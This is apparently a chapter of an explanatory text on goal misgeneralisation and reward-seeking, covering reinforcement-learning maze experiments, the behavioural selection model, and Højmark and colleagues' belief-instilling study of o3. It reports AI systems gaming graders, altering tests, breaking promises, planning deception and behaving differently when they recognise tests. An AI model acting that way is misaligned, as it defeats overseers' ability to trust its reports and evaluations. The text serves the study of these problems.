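Friedl and colleagues are mainly concerned with an agent that answers questions. In one of their examples, a developer uses a human engineer's labels to train an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct. If every training label is right, an honest agent, which reports its own best judgement, can get full marks. So can an agent that predicts what the engineer would conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

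Suppose the two agents then receive 100 new pieces of code, each with a subtle bug, and the engineer would miss 30 of the bugs. If both agents can find every bug, the honest agent reports all 100. The evaluation simulator reports the 70 the engineer would catch and passes the other 30 pieces as correct, even though it found those bugs too.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may produce the evaluation simulator. Perfect feedback doesn't prevent this, because developers can give perfect feedback only on questions they can check. The theorem doesn't show how likely this outcome is.

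If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator, meaning it gives the answer it expects from the evaluator. Giving the answer it believes would sometimes lose it reward. This happens because the reward is faulty, not because it is ambiguous. Mistakes that the agent can't predict may do no harm, because its best guess about the evaluator's answer can still be its best guess about the truth.

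We know the two agents in this example have different objectives because Friedl and colleagues stipulated it. With a trained agent, we have to infer the difference. This also makes it hard to decide whether a language model has learned to seek reward for its own sake.

### The first experiments

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act by trial and error. They adapted video games that generate a new level for each run, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

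In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but often went straight past the coin.

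The coin may still have had some influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed it far less often.

#### What the CoinRun agent was after

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as moving right, and grant that other objectives may fit. We can also vary the planner:

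- The agent aims to get as far right as possible and finds its way there.
- The agent aims to reach the coin but recognises it only beside the end wall.
- The agent has a habit of moving right, together with skill at jumping over things, and the habit would persist whatever its objective.

All three would pass a coin in the middle of a level and carry on. Training with a few randomly placed coins could also correct all three, by giving the agent a new objective, teaching it to recognise coins in other places, or breaking its habit. The success of this training therefore doesn't show which explanation was right.

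One further test did rule out a candidate, that the agent chose its moves in order to reach the end wall. The training method has two linked parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates the reward to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

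"Reach the wall" is therefore a poor description of the actor's objective, even though it describes what the critic valued. An observer who inferred the objective from the critic would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

#### Cheese, lines and keys

In a second game, the agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, by which point the corner was already an unreliable guide to the cheese.

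Another maze experiment tested whether an agent followed colour or shape. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the line blocked its way to the gem. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because the training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well.

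In the last game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures, in the corner of the screen, of the keys it was holding.

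The agent may have learned to collect keys as a goal in itself. Or its only goal may be to open chests, and it may be relying on a stored estimate of a key's value that was accurate when keys were scarce. Agent G in the corridor made the same mistake when it kept its old cell values after the building work. Both explanations predict that the agent will collect too many keys, so the number it collects can't show which one is correct.

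#### Other kinds of system

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem also occurs outside these games. Langosco and colleagues took the term from this work. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the system to remain capable in the new setting and to behave consistently with some unintended goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally, and several goals can fit the same behaviour.

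One of the five examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order without being told the order. In training it shared the environment with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even while it received negative rewards. A sensible planner with only a false belief about its partner could have used those rewards to correct the belief, so the result is evidence against that explanation. The agent could still be a planner that had learned to ignore rewards because it never needed them while the expert was there.

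In another example, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields for protection from monsters. It trained in runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Like the keys, the shields were useful for something else during training, so the agent may have learned to pursue them as a goal in itself, or it may overestimate their usefulness.

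A third agent kept learning as it harvested trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While it was still clumsy, cutting as many trees as it could was close to the best policy. As its skill improved, it kept cutting as fast as possible and destroyed the forest. The other two cases are language models. One, Gopher, was given examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question first.

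Shah and colleagues note that they built many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples establish that it can happen but not how often. They also acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralisation does not predict which of the possible goals a system will learn.

### How often must training show the difference?

A natural remedy is to include some levels in training where the intended and unintended goals require different actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these *distinguishing* levels and the unintended goal a *proxy*. They studied how many distinguishing levels an agent needs.

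A few distinguishing levels may not be enough, because training never finds an exactly optimal policy. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels. If 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training can stop while it still pursues the proxy. If 95 per cent of the levels it meets in use are distinguishing and it loses 0.8 in each, its average loss is 0.76.

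This result, too, is about what may happen, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues make no assumption about which of the nearly optimal agents training tends to produce.

Their alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that selects levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. A policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.

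They tested this in three grid worlds. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed to produce the intended behaviour.

| Environment | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1 per cent |
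| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10 per cent |

The 2 per cent that largely cured the CoinRun agent is therefore not a general rule.

Below these shares, agents from standard training still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy in distinguishing levels. This shows they had not simply lost their skill, but not that the mouse's goal was to be in the corner. The cheese was nearly always there during training, so a mouse whose goal was to get cheese had little to gain from looking for it. Training could have left that mouse with a planner that never checks where the cheese is.

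#### Training against an adversary

In practice, the adversary has to find distinguishing levels and estimate the agent's regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of finding levels. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and reuses them. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels. They combined each method with two estimates of regret. The ordinary estimate is the highest reward the agent has obtained in a level minus its latest average reward there. The "oracle" estimate replaces that highest reward with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates.

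They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was highly robust in all three environments at every share above zero. Replay with the ordinary estimate was the least robust overall.

With keys and chests, ACCEL with the ordinary estimate did worse than standard training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and opens one on average. Its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2, but the ordinary estimate uses the agent's best result so far, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the adversary isn't pushed to choose that level. The estimate is likely to be too low in distinguishing levels, because chests are scarce there and the agent is unlikely to get a high reward by chance.

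When there were no distinguishing levels to start with, the methods in the main experiments could not find any, because their edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment with edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even when it started with no distinguishing levels.

The approach also requires a correct reward in the distinguishing levels, which is easy to supply for cheese in a maze. But a developer who has overlooked a kind of situation may well have written the wrong reward for it, and the adversary would then train the agent to do the wrong thing there. Similarly, finding more code with subtle bugs would not help the engineer who can't detect them.

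### Predicting preferences from an agent's training history

The experiments so far show that training can produce an unintended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal training will produce. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

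Brown and Young tested every agent with pairs of objects. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

These choices were mostly consistent, though nothing in the training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. If an agent picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the scores imply that it will pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This average covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which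 had also trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, and excludes pairs in which the agent had almost no preference.

Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, and the cross was the most influential feature. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent, which chose the yellow gem over the red line, also followed colour. The general preference for shape therefore does not reliably predict what a particular agent will choose.

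After training on a second goal, agents also continued to value features that only the first goal had. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

#### How the prediction works

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is a weighted combination of these numbers, and the simulated agent is more likely to reach an object with a higher value. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal, until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. To simulate training on a second goal, it starts with the numbers from the end of the first simulation.

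A simplified version shows why early goals persist. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red ring, its value is already 0.5 because it is red. The remaining 0.5 is divided equally between its two features:

| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring | After the red ring alone |
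|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Crosses keep their value, red gains value, and rings gain half as much as they would have without the earlier training. If we offer this agent a blue cross and a blue ring, it will tend to choose the cross, even though it trained on a ring more recently.

The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. In the fitted model, the relevant strength is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. These figures fit the different behaviour of the red-cross and red-diamond agents. Training on a red cross mostly raises the value of crosses, while training on a red diamond raises the value of red slightly more than the value of diamonds.

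Brown and Young measured error as the divergence between the predicted and actual frequencies of the three outcomes, where zero is perfect. On training histories not used to fit the model, their model's error was 0.153, compared with 0.207 for a version that considered only the last goal and 0.368 for a uniform guess. A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.155, so order made little difference overall. A model fitted only to agents with one goal had an error of 0.185 on agents with two, much better than the 0.378 from guessing.

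This is consistent with the result that an agent's observed behaviour places no limit on what it will do elsewhere, because the method also used data on how other agents with the same kind of network behaved in the test mazes. It relied on the assumption that a new agent would generalise as they did. The evidence for that assumption covers one network design, one learning algorithm and one sort of maze, with one training run per history.

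#### What the scores measure

It is harder to say whether these agents learned a wrong objective. An agent trained on a red cross received no information about whether a blue cross or a red ring is better, so neither choice goes against its reward. Brown and Young therefore use the term goal generalisation and treat misgeneralisation as a special case.

Consistent choices also don't show that the scores represent what an agent wants. Suppose it picks a blue cross over a red ring. It may value crosses of any colour, or it may value only red crosses and identify them mainly by their outline, in which case the blue cross is a mistake. If its recognition is equally fallible in every maze, both explanations give the same scores for all 276 pairs, so we would need other evidence, such as an inspection of its network, to tell whether the agent wanted the blue cross or mistook it for a red one.

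## Does the same ambiguity arise in large language models?

The same ambiguity arises in large language models, where it is harder to remove than in a maze. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a *grader*, usually an automated process such as a set of tests for code, scores each answer. As with the honest agent and the evaluation simulator, a model that does what its developers intend can give the same answers as one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward.

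*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency *reward-seeking*. In an example selected for the paper, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

Training on distinguishing levels taught the mouse to go for the cheese, but the same method may not correct a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker does whatever the developer rewards. If it also guesses the grader's preferences correctly in the new situations, training has nothing to penalise.

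### Which motives does training select?

Researchers often approach this problem with the *behavioural selection model*. *Physics of RL* summarises its simplest form as the claim that patterns of thought that correlate with high reward will grow stronger during reinforcement learning. But training acts on behaviour, so it equally favours all motives that lead to the same well-rewarded behaviour.

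The model distinguishes three families of motive that could earn the highest reward. For a coding assistant whose reward depends on passing tests, they correspond to these planner-objective pairs:

| Family | Objective | Planner | In training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something close to it, such as staying in use | Works out what the grader will reward | Passes the tests | Probably acts as if a grader were still present |
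| Scheming | A distant outcome that needs long-run influence | Works out that a good score now brings influence later | Passes the tests | Seeks influence, and stops pleasing graders when this no longer helps |
| Patchwork | Many narrow aims, each active in some contexts | Mostly habits and shortcuts | Passes the tests | Depends on which aims the new situation triggers |

The first family includes more than reward-seeking because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues, several related motives are at least as plausible. These motives can lead to different actions. If developers credibly offer a high score for harmful behaviour, an agent that wants only the score will accept, but an agent that wants to stay in use will refuse if it expects the developers to retrain any model that accepts.

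In the second family, almost any distant objective fits the training record. Whether a schemer's objective is to cure a disease or make paperclips, it needs influence first, and passing the tests is a way to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann could connect any objective to any policy, but they needed some odd planners to do it, whereas a schemer can be an excellent planner.

The patchwork family can fit any behaviour, since a narrow aim can be as specific as "close the bracket here". In that extreme form, it is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. We therefore can't use the family to predict behaviour until we say which aims it contains.

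The table omits the motive that developers intend because real graders make mistakes. If 20 of 1,000 coding tasks have a faulty test that accepts only a wrong answer, a model that always writes correct code scores 980 and a model that aims to pass the tests scores 1,000, so training slightly favours the second model. If the developers repair the 20 tests, both models score 1,000 and training favours neither.

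#### What the model leaves out

When several motives earn the same reward, selection doesn't change their relative strength, so the outcome depends on how strong each was initially. The behavioural selection model treats these initial strengths like a prior in Bayesian reasoning. A motive may start out strong because it is common in human writing, is simple for a network to represent, or needs little computation. Current models also finish training well short of the highest possible reward, so initial strengths can matter more than selection.

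The chance that training produces a schemer depends on how likely each distant objective is, as well as on how many a model could have. The number alone is therefore little reason to expect schemers, though some argue that it makes them likely. If a thousand distant objectives each have a one-in-a-million chance, they add up to 0.1 per cent, which is less than a single reward-seeking motive with a chance of 1 per cent.

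The solution a model learns may also depend on which strategies it happens to try first, an effect that *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model that never tries a certain way of cheating is never rewarded for it, however large the reward would be. Developers also shape motives more directly, by training models on written descriptions of how they should behave, which an account based on rewards does not easily explain.

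The largest omission is probably what happens after training. A system that keeps learning, shares memory with other copies of itself, or reflects on its aims could develop motives that no grader selected.

### A model trained to cheat

An experiment at Anthropic shows that even a strange model can be hard to assign to one family. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated often on graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused harmful requests. Its refusals became unreliable when the prompt presented a harmful request as a graded task and made the grader clearly visible.

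This behaviour fits a fitness-seeker that wants a grader's approval and has no unusual goal when there is no grader. It also fits a patchwork with one set of habits for graded tasks and another for everything else. Testing the model with a grader that has unfamiliar preferences would help to distinguish the two. An agent that works out what graders want should adapt to the new preferences, while one with fixed habits should keep cheating in the old ways.

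### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran an experiment of this kind. They taught models that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted the opposite. If a model holds both beliefs, every task in which it must choose whom to satisfy is a distinguishing situation.

Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning* to teach the model the grader's taste, because a model might disbelieve a description in the prompt or recognise it as a test. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI system acting on it, so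 that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

The claims concerned matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a compact expression called a comprehension.

#### Why one belief is not enough

A model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This kind of inference confounded the early trials. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership agreed with the law, and so wrote comprehensions.

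They therefore made two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader prefers a feature f and that a rival authority prefers its opposite, and the second learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader, negative if it follows the rival, and near zero if it ignores both. For the style features, Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a very rare or very common habit has little room to change in percentage points. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent multiplies them by less than 1.2.

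The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. These make six pairs. With three style features and two directions for each, every version of o3 needed 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 separately trained copies. Højmark and colleagues studied four versions, saved at different stages of a single capabilities training run that included no safety training.

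#### Results for o3

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late versions, whichever authority the grader opposed. The gap for pairs without the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. A general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described would have raised the gap in all six pairs, so these control pairs are good evidence that the change had to do with graders. The rise varied in size, and was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some comparisons in longer programming exercises.

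The same method also worked on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 per cent | 24 per cent | 16 points |
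| Late | 87 per cent | 9 per cent | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise less often in the second condition, whereas a model that followed the leadership would have broken it more often. Its rate of 87 per cent was also close to its rate before it read any documents, so even then it behaved much like a model that expects a reward for finishing. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

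The late version's honesty depended on a belief about the grader, and could disappear if that belief changed. An observer who saw only the 9 per cent would miss this and think the version fairly honest.

#### Checking the measure

Nobody knows what o3 actually aims at, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose training they controlled. They took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and trained one copy to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the copy trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 points when the choice was between comprehensions and loops.

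On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the copy, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. The training did move the gaps towards the user, but an observer who didn't know the copy's history could have mistaken it for a mild reward-seeker. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the sign of one small gap.

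Two further models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the training had affected the first model more strongly. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a fixed habit of altering tests would not explain why their choice of loops changed.

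However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) points out that a model can cheat from a narrow learned habit without reasoning about reward, and that a reward-seeker can behave well.

#### Which explanations survive

The experiment counts against the idea that the late version of o3 simply does what its developers want, but it doesn't distinguish between the first two families in the table. A model that values approval for its own sake and a model that seeks approval to protect some other aim both follow the grader while a grader is watching, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. A patchwork of aims could also include "find out what the grader likes", active only in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of tasks.

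Another possible explanation is memory, which is part of the planner rather than the objective. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose to publish, the late version recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. An agent that recalls only one of the two preferences will seem to side with whoever holds it. Højmark and colleagues examined several such possibilities, including that later versions absorb the documents better or reason for longer, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise. Forgetting also can't explain another selected transcript, in which the model recalled both preferences, described its own plan as deception and carried it out.

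The training on documents may also have had unintended effects, since Højmark and colleagues did not compare the trained models with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. The evidence of a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Safety training might have changed the result, although a reader observed in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader even after safety training.

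### Why varied training may favour general strategies

The rise in o3 raises the question of why reward-seeking would spread at all if it earns no more than the intended behaviour. Part of the answer is a piece of arithmetic from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. Imagine that 20 per cent of a model's answers have a confident tone. They earn an average reward of 0.8 and the other answers earn 0.6, so the overall average is 0.64. If a round of training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share of confident answers becomes 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.64 = 0.25. The equation gives the same rise of 0.05:

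change in the trait's share = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward = 0.032 / 0.64 = 0.05.

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much reward and the trait vary together. The full equation has a second term for changes that don't come from this reweighting, such as when training on one answer alters the model's other answers.

The confident tone may have accompanied good answers without itself earning the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, and a separate trait correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

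By the same arithmetic, if reward-seeking and the intended motive always lead to the same reward, the difference between them has no covariance with reward, so selection through the first term favours neither. Reward-seeking can gain an advantage only from faulty graders or from how learning in one task carries over to another.

*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and a rough calculation shows how carrying over could have that effect. Let a model succeed 1,000 times, spread evenly over N kinds of task. In 5 per cent of cases it succeeds by working out what the grader wants, and in the rest it uses a habit that is useful only for that kind of task. Each success adds one point to the strength of the strategy that produced it. The general strategy gains 50 points however many kinds of task there are, while each habit gains 950/N:

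| Kinds of task | Gain of the general strategy | Gain of each habit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 190 |
| 19 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.5 |

The amount of training is the same in every row. If the model begins by using the general strategy in only 1 per cent of cases, that strategy gains 10 points and pulls ahead only when there are more than 99 kinds of task. *Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in its own toy model, where enough diversity makes up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking.

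The calculation assumes that the general strategy carries over perfectly and that the habits don't carry over at all. It also applies to any general strategy. "Work out what the developers intend" would gain just as much from variety as "work out what the grader wants", provided the model tried it as often and the graders made no mistakes. So variety may well weaken the patchwork family without helping to distinguish the remaining candidates.

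Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, aims to replace loose arguments of this sort with measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several training pipelines and models. The framework can account for a change in a trait, but whether reward-seeking will prevail in a particular run is an empirical question that depends on how often the model tries it, how much reward it gets and how far it carries over. The o3 results fit the hypothesis about variety but don't test it, because they come from successive stages of one run. A test would compare runs with equal compute and different amounts of variety.

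### When a model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues also published transcripts in which models noticed that a conflict between grader and user was probably a test. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward this. Another concluded that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership. An observer who recorded only the choices would count the first model as loyal to users, although its reasoning suggests it was trying to satisfy graders.

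If a model can recognise tests, they form a separate distribution, and good behaviour in them places no limit on its behaviour elsewhere. Test results can mislead even when recognition is imperfect. For example, a model might recognise 90 per cent of tests and mistake 5 per cent of real situations for tests. If it always behaves well when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it thinks the situation is real, it will misbehave in 1 per cent of tests and 9.5 per cent of real situations. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1 per cent more precisely.

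A model that recognises a test may behave just as well when it sees no sign of one. Its written reasoning doesn't always show whether it would, since a model may take grading into account without mentioning it. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring of internal activity found signs of this in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

Teaching beliefs through documents avoids putting an obvious clue in the prompt, but it works only while models believe the documents. In the online discussion, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might recognize false documents, and thought developers could probably already train current models to do so. A small gap could then mean either that the model doesn't care what its grader wants or that it didn't believe the documents.

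## Why does accurate prediction not prove that a model of an agent is right?

Accurate prediction does not prove that a model of an agent is right, because a wrong model can make the same predictions as the right one in every tested situation. If two models predict those situations equally well, more data from them can't show which model is right. Accuracy in those situations also guarantees little about situations that were rare in the data or missing from it.

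### Evidence that favours neither hypothesis

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose that before watching the commuter, we think she is three times as likely to compare routes each morning as to drive from habit. On an ordinary morning, a left turn has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so each morning multiplies the odds by 1/1, and after 200 mornings they are still 3 to 1. The odds would also stay the same if a left turn had a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, because the ratio would be 0.9/0.9 when she turned left and 0.1/0.1 when she didn't.

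The same mornings can still make us more confident that she compares routes. Suppose we began with probabilities of 0.3 for comparing, 0.1 for habit and 0.6 for tossing a coin at the junction. A coin would produce 200 left turns in a row with a probability of 0.5²⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so ruling it out raises comparing to 0.75 and habit to 0.25. More ordinary mornings can't raise comparing any further, because both remaining hypotheses predict a left turn on each of them. If the bridge closes tomorrow, our best forecast is a probability of about 0.75 that she will turn right.

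An observer may prefer the simpler of two equivalent hypotheses, but that preference belongs in the odds before the data.

### What a test score guarantees

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which they set aside while fitting it. A good score shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples. But if the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data, the score measures the model's errors only on that distribution.

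Suppose a model of an agent makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

If any situation can be up to 200 times as frequent in use as it was in the test, then in the worst case the model is wrong in exactly the situations that become 200 times as frequent. Those situations could make up 0.1 per cent of the test and 20 per cent of use, so the bound on the error rate rises from 0.1 to 20 per cent. To get it back to 0.1 per cent, we would need about 600,000 trials without an error.

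A situation outside the support had a frequency of zero in the test, so multiplying that frequency can't bound how often the situation occurs in use. If 5 per cent of the situations in use are outside the support, the bound rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and a longer test can't remove the extra five points. If all of them are, there is no bound. The limits on the medical AI's choices did extend to new patients, but only on the assumption that the AI maximised a known utility.

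Most models do better than the worst case, but a model can come close to it when different decision procedures produce the same behavior in every observed situation. If the commuter compares routes, a model in which she drives from habit will be right on all 200 ordinary mornings and wrong on every morning when the bridge is closed.

### Centaur

Psychologists are now arguing about how much they can conclude from the accurate predictions of a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and everything a participant has seen and done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next choice.

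Binz and colleagues measure Centaur's error by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Guessing at random between two options scores ln 2 = 0.69. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists designed for particular kinds of task.

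| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. The nearly one million choices in the test all come from experiments that Centaur had trained on, so the test doesn't measure how well it predicts choices in other experiments.

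The other rows test Centaur on something new. In the second, a story about magic carpets replaced one about spaceships. In the third, people chose between three options in a task that had only two in the training data. Centaur was also tested on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. They also report good results in six other new kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

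Centaur has therefore learned something that carries over to new tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested it on more new tasks from a larger collection. It predicted people's behavior better than Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average (standard error 0.10).

It is hard to tell from a model's score on familiar tasks how well it will do on new ones. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller language models on the same transcripts. The scores of the eight models they could compare most fairly ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 on familiar experiments, but from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new ones, a spread almost nine times as wide. All 14 of the models they trained beat the best model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new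 ones.

#### Programmers reading code

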